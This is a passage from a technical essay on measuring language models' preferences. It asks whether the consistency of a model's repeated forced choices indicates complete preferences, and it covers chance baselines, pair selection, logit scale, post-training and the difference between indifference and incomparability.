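where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the fit gives job x a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and job y a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference in means is 0.5, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the predicted probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%, which is close to the 70% in the table. The two need not match exactly, because the procedure fits the means and standard deviations of all 500 outcomes together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed shares overall.

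A prediction near 50% can come from close means or from large variances. If the standard deviation of y rose to 2 and the means stayed the same, the predicted probability would drop to 59%. The formula has no term for incomparability, so the fit represents an even split through means and variances, whatever its cause. It also gives a probability for every pair that was never tested.

Average confidence comes from the raw counts, before any fitting. A Thurstonian model can therefore fit a language model's choices well even when average confidence is low. For example, the language model might pick the better of two similar outcomes only slightly more often, but in line with a single ranking.

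### The completeness result, and newer models

Average confidence correlated with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 80.0% in the February 2025 version and 87.3% in the NeurIPS version, so models with better exam scores tended to repeat their choices more consistently. These figures don't measure the share of pairs on which a model has complete preferences.

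The NeurIPS version adds that GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for a program that answered "A" or "B" at random. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as a form of emerging completeness. They add that confidence alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements", so they also test whether the preferences are transitive and how well a utility function fits them.

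Part of the rise comes from a change in how models handle the format. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models give fewer position-locked answers, in which the model picks the same label even after the options are swapped. Each pair answered this way contributes 50% to the average, so the average rises as these pairs become rarer.

The models in this experiment are now generations old. The proprietary ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all of which their developers have replaced. The open-weight ones included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Several groups have reused parts of the method on newer models.

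Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran the closest check on the trend in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They measured preference strength as the average distance between 50% and the fitted probability that one task beats another. To fit these probabilities, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles a Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve, and added a term for position bias. Preference strength increased with capability. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, because many of the models are near the ceiling on MMLU.

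This supports the trend with newer models, other options and real tasks. Because the measure removes position bias, the result also suggests that the disappearance of position-locked answers doesn't explain the whole trend. But a fitted strength can't be used to update the 90.3% figure, which is a raw share of answers.

Three other projects stay closer to the original prompts or analysis but measure something else:

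- Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. This accuracy depends on which option wins each pair, and a win by 11 to 9 counts as much as a win by 20 to 0.
- Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, gave the original prompt word for word to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare it with other ways of asking. Claude was one of three models that returned too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis.
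- The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and others. Each model answers once in each order and gives a brief reason first. If it picks a different entity after the swap, or refuses, the dashboard records a tie.

With one answer in each order, the confidence for a pair can only be 50% or 100%. The dashboard's data could show how often a model keeps its choice when the options are swapped, but if a model would choose one option 70% of the time, its measured confidence for that pair would be 100% on some runs and 50% on others.

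### Why a random answerer scores 58.8%

An agent that tosses a fair coin for every answer has no preference, yet its average confidence is above 50%. This is because confidence is the share of answers that went to the more frequently chosen option, which exceeds 50% whenever chance puts one option ahead. With two tosses, the answers agree half the time, giving 100% confidence, and differ half the time, giving 50%, so the average is 75%.

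For an even number n of answers, the expected confidence of a fair coin is

1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n answers. With 20 answers, C(20, 10) is 184,756 and 2²¹ is 2,097,152. The second term is therefore 0.088, and the expected confidence is 58.8%. The 58.7% that Mazeika and colleagues report for their random baseline agrees with this to within sampling error.

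| Answers per pair | Expected confidence of a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 10 | 62.3% |
| 20 | 58.8% |
| 40 | 56.3% |
| 100 | 54.0% |

The excess over 50% that chance produces shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. An average of 62% is no more than chance would produce with ten answers, but it is well above chance with 100.

A model can score below the coin's 58.8%. One that always answers "A" gives each option ten of the 20 answers, so its confidence is exactly 50%. One that answers "A" 80% of the time regardless of the options scores about 57%. A small model's score below 58.8% therefore indicates a tendency to favour one label, not that the model is less consistent than chance.

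Missing answers can disturb this balance. Suppose a model always gives "A" when it answers, but refuses four times after the swap. Option x then has ten answers and option y has six, so pooling the counts gives a confidence of 62.5% even though the model has shown no preference. Computing the share for x in each order and then averaging the two shares gives 50% again. Refusals also leave fewer answers, which raises the score expected from chance. Any report of confidence should therefore state how many valid answers each order produced.

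### Correcting for the number of answers

Chance inflates confidence mainly when the true split is close to even, so subtracting 8.8 points from every score would be wrong. With 20 answers, a model that picks x 60% of the time in the long run has an expected confidence of 62.1%. At 70%, the expected confidence is 70.2%, and at 90% the inflation is negligible.

For GPT-4o, the correction for chance is small, roughly two points at most. It would be largest if the answers to every pair were either unanimous or as random as fair coin flips. About 76% of pairs would then have to be unanimous to produce an average of 90.3%, and the long-run average would be about 88%. The correction matters more for weak models, whose scores are closer to those of a fair coin, and for comparisons between experiments that used different numbers of answers.

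The simplest precaution is to compare models only at the same number of answers per pair and to report the score expected from coin flips beside the results. If one experiment collected 100 answers per pair and another collected 20, the tester can draw 20 at random from each 100, ten for each order of the options, and recompute the score.

Another option is to measure agreement between the two orders. Let a be the share of answers that pick x when x is option A, and b the share when x is option B. The probability that an answer drawn from the first order and one drawn from the second pick the same outcome is

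ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Because a and b come from separate answers, chance does not inflate this number on average, even with few answers. A model that always picks x scores 100%, a fair coin has an expected score of 50%, and a model that always says "A" scores 0%. The coin and the position habit are therefore 50 points apart on agreement, but within nine points of each other on confidence. The two measures use different scales, so a steady 90–10 split scores 82% on agreement, and a steady 70–30 split scores 58%.

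### How the choice of pairs moves the average

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead fit their utilities to 8,965 pairs, about 7% of them. They first fit a Thurstonian model to a random set of pairs in which each outcome appears twice, then add up to 500 pairs at a time and refit after each batch. For each batch, they look for pairs that are among the closest 10% in fitted mean and the lowest 20% in how often their outcomes have been compared so far. If too few pairs qualify, they relax these limits or add random pairs.

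Comparing outcomes that are close in preference is an efficient way to build a ranking. Asking whether a model prefers $10 to an asteroid impact reveals almost nothing new, whereas close comparisons determine the order of neighbouring outcomes. But average confidence will be much lower on these close pairs than on the full set of pairs.

The Thurstonian formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the mean utilities of the outcomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times that of each outcome's random draws. In the long run, confidence then averages about 90% across random pairs. With the same preferences, it averages about 57% across the tenth of pairs with the closest mean utilities, or about 61% when measured with 20 answers per pair.

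Mazeika and colleagues evaluate the fit on random pairs that they held out from fitting. They define average confidence over "all edges in the preference graph", where an edge is a pair of outcomes. That phrase could refer to the fitting pairs, the held-out pairs or both, and it is unclear from the paper which produced the 90.3%. The random baseline doesn't help identify the set, because random choices would give the same average confidence on any pairs. Average confidence could differ a lot between the sets. Under the assumptions above, but with less noise in the draws, a model that averaged 90% on the closest tenth of pairs would average about 99% on random pairs.

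Later studies have chosen pairs in other ways, which makes their results harder to compare:

- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares new statements with a fixed pool of 30 reference outcomes from the original set. Confidence then depends on how close each statement happens to be to those 30.
- Wang and colleagues pair questions only across categories, such as a request to explain a concept with a request for relationship advice. Leaving out pairs within a category probably removes many close calls and raises the measured strength.
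- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) covers every pair in a dataset, such as a collection of jokes. It also replaces "A" and "B" with randomly drawn letters and uses four versions of the instructions. Pooling over these changes makes the result less dependent on any one label or wording.

To describe a model's preferences over a whole set of options, the tester should average its confidence over a random sample of all pairs. A sample of 1,000 pairs estimates the average for the full set to within about 1.6 percentage points with 95% probability, even in the worst case. With 20 answers per pair, this takes 20,000 answers. The tester should also publish the distribution of confidence across pairs, because models with the same average can differ greatly in how many pairs might conceal a gap. For example, an average of 90.3% could come from a model that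 splits nearly every pair about 90 to 10, or from one that is unanimous on 81% of pairs and position-locked on the rest.

Even a random sample gives no information about options outside the set. A list that mixes asteroid impacts with coffee mugs contains many easy comparisons, while a list of 500 jobs similar to x and y would contain few.

### Three measures that go by the name of confidence

Researchers also use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to an answer token, or the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is. Both measures take less compute than counting repeated answers.

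| | Answer frequency | Token probability | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per pair | 20 or more | 2, one in each order | 1 or 2 |
| Access needed | text output | logits or token probabilities | text output |
| Effect of chance | inflates close splits | none if the model answers directly | depends on how much the stated number varies |
| Main difficulty | cost | reasoning before the answer | unclear meaning |

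If a model answers immediately with a single letter at a temperature of 1, the frequency of each letter estimates its share of the combined token probability of "A" and "B". Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling error, so a model that is evenly split between the labels scores exactly 50%. But testers often can't access the probabilities and have to estimate them from repeated answers, as Buchanan and Foster did with private models.

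The tester must also decide how to combine the results from the two orders. With the logit gaps of 3 and 1, averaging the two probabilities gives x a confidence of 61%, while Buchanan and Foster's correction for position gives 73%. A token-based confidence is therefore meaningful only together with the formula used to calculate it.

The two measures differ more when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose seven out of ten chains of reasoning favour job x and three favour job y. After each one, the model may give a token probability of 99% to the letter that its reasoning supports, although it picks x in only about 70% of runs. To recover the 70%, the tester must sample the reasoning many times, which removes most of the saving.

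Any model can give a percentage for its confidence, but the meaning of that percentage is uncertain. If a model writes that it prefers job x with 80% confidence, the figure could describe how often it would pick x again, how strongly it prefers x, or how likely it is that x is the better job. When questions have correct answers, researchers can check the stated percentages against the share of answers that are right. Preference questions have no correct answers, so researchers can only compare the percentage with the model's other answers and choices.

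*UtilityBench* (2026) compares all three measures on questions where the model's answers can be wrong and mistakes have different costs. Stated confidence ranked the responses better than the model's decision to answer or refuse. Asking for a stated confidence also made the token probabilities more informative, perhaps because it led the model to express its uncertainty while writing. Because one measurement can alter another, a tester comparing them on preferences should collect each in a separate conversation. These results come from questions with right and wrong answers, so they do not establish that the measures agree on preferences.

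Related work on questions without a correct answer gives reason for doubt. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes how Ren and colleagues (2026) compared what 42 models reported about their own wellbeing with their choices between pairs of experiences. The average correlation was 0.47, so the two methods overlapped but often disagreed. Hung cites work by Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who also found that models' statements about themselves can conflict with their choices in a behavioural task. These experiments measure what models favour rather than how confident they are, so they bear only indirectly on stated percentages.

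Hung's own experiment shows how much the format can matter. He put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, to the models in five formats. One was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*, and another asked the model to predict a choice it was about to make. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. Only 12.4% would remain if the format changed. In simulated data where format had no effect, the format-dependent share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. The outcomes were few and all concerned the models themselves, and the forced choice and the prediction were only two of the five formats. Still, a model that repeats its forced choices with high confidence might rank the same outcomes differently in another format.

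A tester who wants to replace repeated answers with a measure that needs fewer queries can first try both on a few hundred random pairs. For direct one-letter answers from an open-weight model, answer frequencies and token probabilities should match within sampling error. A larger difference suggests a mistake in the setup, such as a different temperature or prompt. For stated percentages, the tester has to repeat the comparison for each model and type of question, because agreement on questions about jobs would not guarantee agreement on questions about shutdown.

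## When confidence is a fair substitute for completeness and when it misleads

Confidence measures how consistently a model answers, and completeness is whether it ranks the options at all. Whether confidence can substitute for completeness depends on how a model would answer if it had no ranking.

### The argument for the substitute

A forced answer can depend on the content of the options or on factors unrelated to their value, such as the label, the position and the random draw of the token. Content should determine most of the answers if the model ranks jobs x and y, but the unrelated factors have to determine them if it has no ranking. In that case, the pooled answers should fall near 50%, because the tester asks in both orders. A position habit then pushes half the answers towards each job, and random sampling favours neither. If the model instead picks x in both orders, in several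 wordings and in several languages, something that stayed the same must be responsible, and the obvious candidate is a ranking.

The argument has some statistical force. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives 18 or more answers to one option in only about one pair in 2,500. A tester who finds that most pairs reach 90% can rule out coin tossing. To get from there to completeness, the tester needs five assumptions:

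1. Without a ranking, the model falls back on features that the tester varies. A rule such as "take the higher salary" breaks this assumption, because it depends on content and survives every swap and rewording.
2. A model that falls back on chance splits its answers roughly evenly.
3. Indifference is rare. Otherwise low confidence counts against completeness even though indifference satisfies it.
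4. Noise is small compared with the strength of the model's preferences, so weak rankings do not look like missing ones.
5. The amount of noise is similar in all the models under comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues describe their proxy partly as whether a model "becomes less indifferent" across comparisons. This raises a problem for the third assumption, because becoming less indifferent does not make a model's preferences more complete. Their caution that the preferences may be "merely random arrangements" concerns cycles, which they address by testing transitivity and how well a utility model fits. Neither test addresses the first assumption, because an agent that fills gaps in its preferences by a fixed rule can pass both. They acknowledge that undecided pairs would leave edges missing from a preference graph, but forcing a choice adds an edge for every pair tested.

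The more often a model uses a fixed rule to answer pairs it doesn't rank, the less reliably high confidence indicates a ranking. Suppose a model ranks half of all pairs and answers those with high confidence. If it chooses at random on the rest, it ranks almost every high-confidence pair. If it instead applies a fixed rule to 40% of the unranked pairs, it answers those with high confidence too. They make up 20% of all pairs, so two in seven of the high-confidence pairs are ones the model doesn't rank.

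### Four combinations of completeness and confidence

The table gives an example of each combination, using job x ($60,000 and 20 free hours a week) and job y ($45,000 and 30 free hours).

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | The agent values a weekly hour at $500 of annual salary, so x is clearly better. It picks x nearly every time. | The agent finds the jobs equally good and tosses a coin. |
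| **Incomplete** | The agent values an hour somewhere between $1,000 and $2,000 and cannot say more. It takes the higher salary whenever it is undecided, so it always picks x. | The agent is undecided over the same range and tosses a coin. |

Judging completeness by confidence gives the right result for the agent that clearly prefers x and for the undecided agent that tosses a coin, but the wrong result for the other two agents. Confidence is therefore a fair substitute only where agents like those last two are uncommon.

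An agent that finds all 500 outcomes in the *Utility Engineering* list equally good has complete and transitive preferences, and a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number represents them exactly. Yet its long-run average confidence is 50%, the lowest possible value. If it later developed strong preferences among the outcomes, its confidence might rise to 90% or more, but its preferences would have been complete the whole time.

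A complete agent can also score low because its preferences are weak. An agent that values an hour at $1,450 prefers x to y by the equivalent of only $500 a year, and a little noise in its answers would bring its confidence close to 50%.

Even if all five assumptions hold, average confidence estimates how many pairs a model ranks, not whether its preferences satisfy the completeness axiom. GPT-4o's average of 90.3% could come from unanimous answers on about four-fifths of the pairs and even splits on the rest. Even on this most favourable reading, the model would leave about a fifth of the pairs unranked and so violate the axiom. A tester could call the preferences complete only by treating those pairs as cases of indifference or weak preference, and confidence provides no grounds for doing so.

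### An agent with two criteria and no settled weights

An undecided agent can choose without following a fixed rule or flipping a fair coin. Suppose an agent judges options on two criteria but has no settled view of how much each should count. Option x scores 3 points higher than option y on the first criterion and 2 points lower on the second. Each option is better on one criterion, so the two are incomparable if preferences are represented by a set of utility functions.

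When forced to answer, the agent draws a weight w between 0 and 1 for the first criterion, gives the second the remaining 1 − w, and picks the option with the higher weighted total. The lead of x is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2,

so the agent picks x whenever w exceeds 0.4. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the weights. The Beta distributions in the table all have an average weight of 0.5 and differ only in their spread.

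| Distribution of the weight | Standard deviation | How often the agent picks x |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), which is uniform | 0.29 | 60% |
| Beta(5,5) | 0.15 | 73% |
| Beta(10,10) | 0.11 | 81% |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.05 | 98% |

In every row, x leads by 3 on one criterion and trails by 2 on the other, so the incomparability is the same. Confidence, however, ranges from barely above chance to near certainty.

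Benavoli and colleagues derive a general formula for this case. Let t be the average weight on the first criterion, and let s measure how tightly the weights cluster around it. For large s, the probability of picking x is approximately

Φ( (td₁ + (1 − t)d₂) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) ), with τ² = t(1 − t)/s,

where d₁ and d₂ are the leads of x on the two criteria and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution of the Thurstonian model. Beta(50,50) corresponds to t = 0.5 and s = 100, so τ is 0.05. With d₁ = 3 and d₂ = −2, the formula gives Φ(0.5/0.25) = Φ(2), or 97.7%.

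The formula has the same form as one for noisy choice based on a single utility function, the weighted average of the two criteria. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a fully rational person with two utility functions, if forced to choose, looks like someone with one utility function who sometimes makes mistakes. An observer would therefore mistake a gap in the person's preferences for noise. Applying this result to language models assumes that a model's randomness acts like a varying weight. That is plausible for a model that reasons before it answers, since it may emphasize pay in one chain of reasoning and free time in another, but this is still a conjecture.

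One could reasonably object that an agent whose weights come from Beta(50,50) nearly has a complete preference for x, and that 98% describes it well. Such an agent has almost settled on equal weights, and Benavoli and colleagues themselves describe their distribution as an intention to use the weight t with some variability. If the same narrow distribution governs the agent's answers in every setting, the objection is correct, and calling the pair incomparable makes little practical difference.

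Confidence misleads if the question's wording sets the weights. Suppose one wording draws attention to the first criterion and leads to Beta(50,50), while another draws attention to the second and leads to Beta(30,70), with an average weight of 0.3. The agent picks x 98% of the time under the first wording and y 98% of the time under the second. Either wording alone gives high confidence, but when the results are pooled, the agent picks each option 50% of the time. So confidence is a fair substitute for completeness only to the extent that the tester has varied whatever might set the weights. Swapping the order of the options is unlikely to be enough.

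An agent with random weights is also certain when one option is even slightly better on every criterion, but wavers when the options involve a trade-off. Suppose x⁺ scores 0.1 higher than x on both criteria. The agent always picks x⁺ over x, because x⁺ is better at every weight. Against y, x⁺ leads by 3.1 on one criterion and trails by 1.9 on the other, so with uniform weights the agent picks it only 62% of the time. If all the noise came from separate random draws for each option, as in the Thurstonian model, x⁺ and x should be one of the hardest pairs to choose between because they are so similar. Certainty on such pairs, together with wavering on trade-offs, is therefore a sign of unsettled weights. It isn't proof, because an agent with complete preferences might find similar options easier to compare.

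A gap can also arise with a single criterion. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has one utility function but cannot tell apart two options whose utilities differ by less than a threshold σ. If allowed to decline to choose, this person declines on every such pair. If forced to choose, they pick the better option with probability Φ(difference/(√2σ)), which is 50% when the utilities are equal and rises to 76% at the threshold. Someone who says they can't distinguish two options could therefore still pick the better one in about three out of four forced choices.

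### Consistency and strength of preference in people

Psychologists and economists have long used the consistency of people's choices to measure how strongly they prefer one option. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people the same bets many times at different stakes. As the possible winnings increased, people gradually accepted more often instead of jumping from never to always, so how often they accepted a bet indicated how attractive it was.

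In *Confidence in Value-Based Choice* (De Martino et al., 2013), participants chose between snacks, rated how confident they were in each choice, and bid money for each snack. The researchers used the bids to estimate how much each participant valued each snack. Participants' stated confidence was higher when the values were further apart, and their choices followed the values more closely when their confidence was high.

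Both experiments support using confidence as a rough measure of strength of preference, but they are less helpful on completeness. The researchers compared choices with a scale of value on which they had placed each option, and such a scale cannot represent a person who has no ranking. Other studies, cited by Benavoli and colleagues, explain many patterns in human behaviour as a choice in two stages. A person first uses an incomplete ranking to rule out every option that some alternative beats, then picks from the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. If the secondary criterion is stable, the person will answer consistently even about options that the incomplete ranking does not compare.

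Low consistency is ambiguous as well, because some people vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between lotteries, repeating the same question several times in a row and telling them beforehand that they would do so. Forgetting or changed circumstances could therefore hardly explain a switch. A large majority still gave different answers to at least one repeated question, mostly where neither lottery was clearly better. Some participants paid a small amount to let a coin toss decide.

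One explanation is that these people strictly preferred a mixture of the two lotteries to either lottery alone. They would then have a ranking, so their preferences would still be complete, but they would violate the independence axiom, because someone who maximises expected utility never values a mixture above the better of its parts.

Incomplete preferences could also explain a near-even split. The agent in the earlier example scores jobs by pay plus hours and by pay plus twice the hours. Job x beats job y by 5 points on the first score and loses by 5 on the second. A fair coin toss between them has an expected shortfall of only 2.5 points from the better job on each score, so an agent that wants to limit its largest expected shortfall has a reason to toss the coin. A near-even split could therefore come from indifference, a taste for mixing, or a hedge between criteria that the agent cannot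 weigh against each other.

In a standard test, a language model cannot alternate between x and y across repetitions, because each repetition is a new conversation. It can mix the options only by giving both labels substantial probability, and there is evidence that models do this badly.

### Why a model without a ranking may not answer evenly

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can produce random answers with given probabilities. It compares base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the instruction-tuned versions were further from the target distributions than the base versions. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on both targets with five possible outcomes.

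The developers of OLMo-2 have released the model at each stage of its training, which shows where the problem grows.

| OLMo-2 stage | What the stage adds | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Base | text prediction only | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
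| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

The distance is total variation, which for a coin toss is the gap between the model's probability of heads and the target. For a fair coin, a distance of 0.442 would mean the model gave one side a probability of about 94% and the other about 6%. The targets in the experiment were not all coin tosses, so this only gives an idea of the scale.

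These results cast doubt on the second assumption in the argument for using confidence as a substitute for completeness. A model might give the same answer nearly every time even if it has no ranking of the two options. If it always picks the option labeled "A", averaging over both orders brings the pooled confidence back to 50%. But if it always picks the more familiar phrase or the option with the larger number, it picks the same option in either order, and so appears to have a strong preference.

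A tester can check for this with pairs that give a model little basis for a ranking, such as two invented goods with made-up names. High pooled confidence on such pairs would show that wording can produce stable answers. Buchanan and Foster used pairs of identical options to detect position habits, but those pairs cannot work here because swapping identical options leaves the question unchanged.

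### Temperature, logit scale and post-training

Confidence can also rise without any change in the ranking. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 turns a 60 to 40 split into 98 to 2, and multiplying the logits by ten at a fixed temperature has the same effect. The tester chooses the temperature and can report it, but the scale of the logits is a property of the model, and it varies a lot.

Buchanan and Foster estimate this scale for the twelve models in their portfolio experiment. They fit each model's choices with a simple utility function, expected return minus a penalty for risk, and measure how far the logits move when utility rises by one percentage point of return. The estimates run from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B), which is nearly forty times as large. If two portfolios differed in utility by two percentage points of return, Gemma would pick the better one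 about 95% of the time and Llama about 52%, at a temperature of 1 and with any position bias removed.

Gemma and Llama did about equally well on monotonicity and transitivity, yet a tester who used confidence to judge completeness would conclude that Gemma has a preference and Llama has almost none.

A test can check whether low confidence comes from a small logit scale by including pairs of options that differ in only one respect, such as salaries of $60,000 and $61,000 with equal free time. If a model picks the higher salary in 98% of answers, its logits are large enough to express a small difference, so a small logit scale doesn't explain why it picks x over y only 60% of the time. If it picks the higher salary only 55% of the time, its low confidence on other pairs may only reflect a small logit scale.

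Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, is one process that concentrates probability on fewer answers. Most of the evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compare three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on question-answering benchmarks and find that tuning consistently raised the models' confidence in their answers, while accuracy changed little.

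An earlier study, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), found a similar pattern when it compared the base model Pythia with Dolly, a version of Pythia trained to follow instructions. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, was 1.32 for Pythia and 0.92 for Dolly. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly. Dolly starts from Pythia's weights, so a difference in the original training cannot explain the change.

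*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows fully documented models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports that first-token probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. It attributes the increase during reinforcement learning to rewards that mark each answer only as right or wrong, which discourage the model from spreading probability over close alternatives.

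Grading may add to the effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing always improves a model's expected score. It also cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Repeating a question within one conversation, with the earlier answers still in view, could therefore inflate the measured consistency.

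A preference question has no correct answer, so none of these experiments shows directly that post-training raises confidence in preferences. But the experiments measure the same token probabilities that determine a forced choice. If post-training generally concentrates those probabilities, it could turn a slight lean towards x into a near-certain answer without any new comparison of x and y.

### What could produce the correlation with capability

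Mazeika and colleagues found that average confidence rises with a model's score on the MMLU exam. Temperature cannot explain this if they used the same setting for every model. Part of the rise occurs because higher-scoring models less often pick the option in the same position regardless of its content, but Wang and colleagues found a similar trend after removing position bias.

Logit scale is a more plausible explanation. In both open-weight families where Buchanan and Foster tested two sizes of the same generation, the larger model had the larger scale (0.162 against 0.039 for Llama 3.1, and 0.632 against 0.311 for Qwen 3). If that held generally, larger models would be more confident than smaller ones even if their rankings were identical. The private models do not show this pattern. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a smaller scale than the lighter Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the estimates for GPT-4o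 and GPT-4o mini are too imprecise to show which is larger. The evidence for this explanation is therefore limited to two pairs of models and one type of question.

Larger models may also interpret the questions better. The smallest models in the *Utility Engineering* experiments had between half a billion and two billion parameters, and a model that can barely interpret the outcome descriptions can't choose between the outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity. The probes performed near chance on the smallest Llama model. Their accuracy rose with model size, approaching that of the utilities fitted directly to the models' choices.

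The probe results are some of the best evidence for using confidence as a substitute for completeness, because they suggest that larger models compute something like a value for each outcome before comparing it with another. But the researchers trained the probes on utilities that came from the forced choices. If a model filled gaps in its preferences by choosing the larger sum of money, it would also encode that sum, and a probe could detect it.

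Confidence might also rise with model size because the outcomes differ more in value for larger models. All the models received the same 500 outcomes but may have interpreted them differently. Mazeika and colleagues point out that their prompts set no common baseline, so a model that treats cancer as already cured might assign little value to news of a cure. These differences could widen or narrow the gap in value between two outcomes.

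Forced choices cannot distinguish this explanation from a change in noise. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in a Thurstonian model leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the answers show only how large the differences in value are relative to the noise. Larger differences in value and less noise would both produce higher confidence.

More capable models could also apply arbitrary rules more reliably. A small model might follow "choose the option that helps more people" only when the numbers are prominent, while a large one follows it however the question is worded. Confidence would then rise with capability even if neither model had any preference about how to weigh lives against money or knowledge. Larger models might instead have more settled rankings, and the correlation between confidence and capability is compatible with both explanations.

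Post-training is the explanation a tester could examine most directly. All the models in the *Utility Engineering* experiments were chat models, from Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 to their successors. Later generations generally score higher on exams but have also been through different post-training, so the correlation between exam scores and confidence doesn't separate the effects of capability and post-training. Mazeika and colleagues included the finished 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, whose earlier stages are public. Running the same forced choices on each stage would hold the model's size and original training fixed. If confidence rose from stage to stage while the order of the fitted utilities and the exam score hardly changed, sharper probabilities would account for much of the rise. The base model may not keep to the requested format, so the tester would need to read the probabilities of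 "A" and "B" directly, and do the same at the later stages.

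## Telling indifference from incomparability in low-confidence answers

A model whose confidence on a pair stays near 50% may rank the two options as equal, have no ranking of them, or have a weak preference hidden by noise or a tendency to favor one answer position. Only the lack of a ranking violates completeness. Repeating the question can't separate these cases, so the tester has to change the options and see how the answers change.

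### What position-locked answers show

In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less than 70% confident. On these pairs, the models tended to choose the same label, whichever option it was attached to. GPT-4o often favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference settles on a placeholder, such as always answering "A", because the format gives it no other way to express indifference. They fitted utilities to the answers with and without averaging over the two orders of the options. Averaging turns an answer that always picks the same position into a 50–50 split. For a wide range of models, it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. They conclude that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality".

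The utility model's fit would also improve if the language model could not compare the options. Suppose the language model always answers "A" when offered jobs x and y. Data from a single order then record a 100% win for whichever job was option A. Nothing about the jobs predicts that result, so the utility model can do no better than predict 50%, an error of 50 percentage points. Averaging over both orders records a tie instead, which removes the error. The result is the same whatever the reason the answers follow the label.

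Incomparability would make the fit slightly worse. If y ties with both x and x⁺ while x⁺ beats x 99% of the time, no utility scale with equal variances can match all three results. The best fit puts y midway between x and x⁺ and predicts 79% for x⁺ against x and 66% for x⁺ against y, missing by 20 and 16 points. But few outcomes in an assorted list of 500 are slight improvements on others, so such misses would barely affect the overall accuracy.

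Buchanan and Foster's pairs of identical portfolios are better evidence that models show position habits when they are indifferent, since all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option to some degree. The conclusion about GPT-4o and Claude requires the converse, that models give position-locked answers only when they are indifferent, but a model that cannot compare two options has just as little reason to depart from its default label.

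### A small improvement as a tie-breaker

Philosophers usually separate indifference from incomparability with the small-improvement test. The test relies on transitivity, so if a model ranks x and y as equal and prefers x⁺ to x, it must also prefer x⁺ to y.

The statistician Leonard Savage described in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) the idea that if someone is indifferent between two acts, an arbitrarily small bonus attached to one should decide the choice. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave an example in which a bonus does not decide it. A married woman hesitates over whether to have an affair for $1,000, and she hesitates just as much when the offer rises to $1,500.

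In the mid-1980s Joseph Raz treated this insensitivity as the mark of incommensurable options. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) cites him and Ruth Chang among the philosophers who hold that two lives can be incomparable in this way, so that adding $1,000 in salary to one would not make it the better life. Chang argued in 2002 that such options may still be comparable through a fourth relation, called parity. Options on a par would still violate completeness, because the axiom allows only preference and indifference.

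### Three thousand dollars or a car

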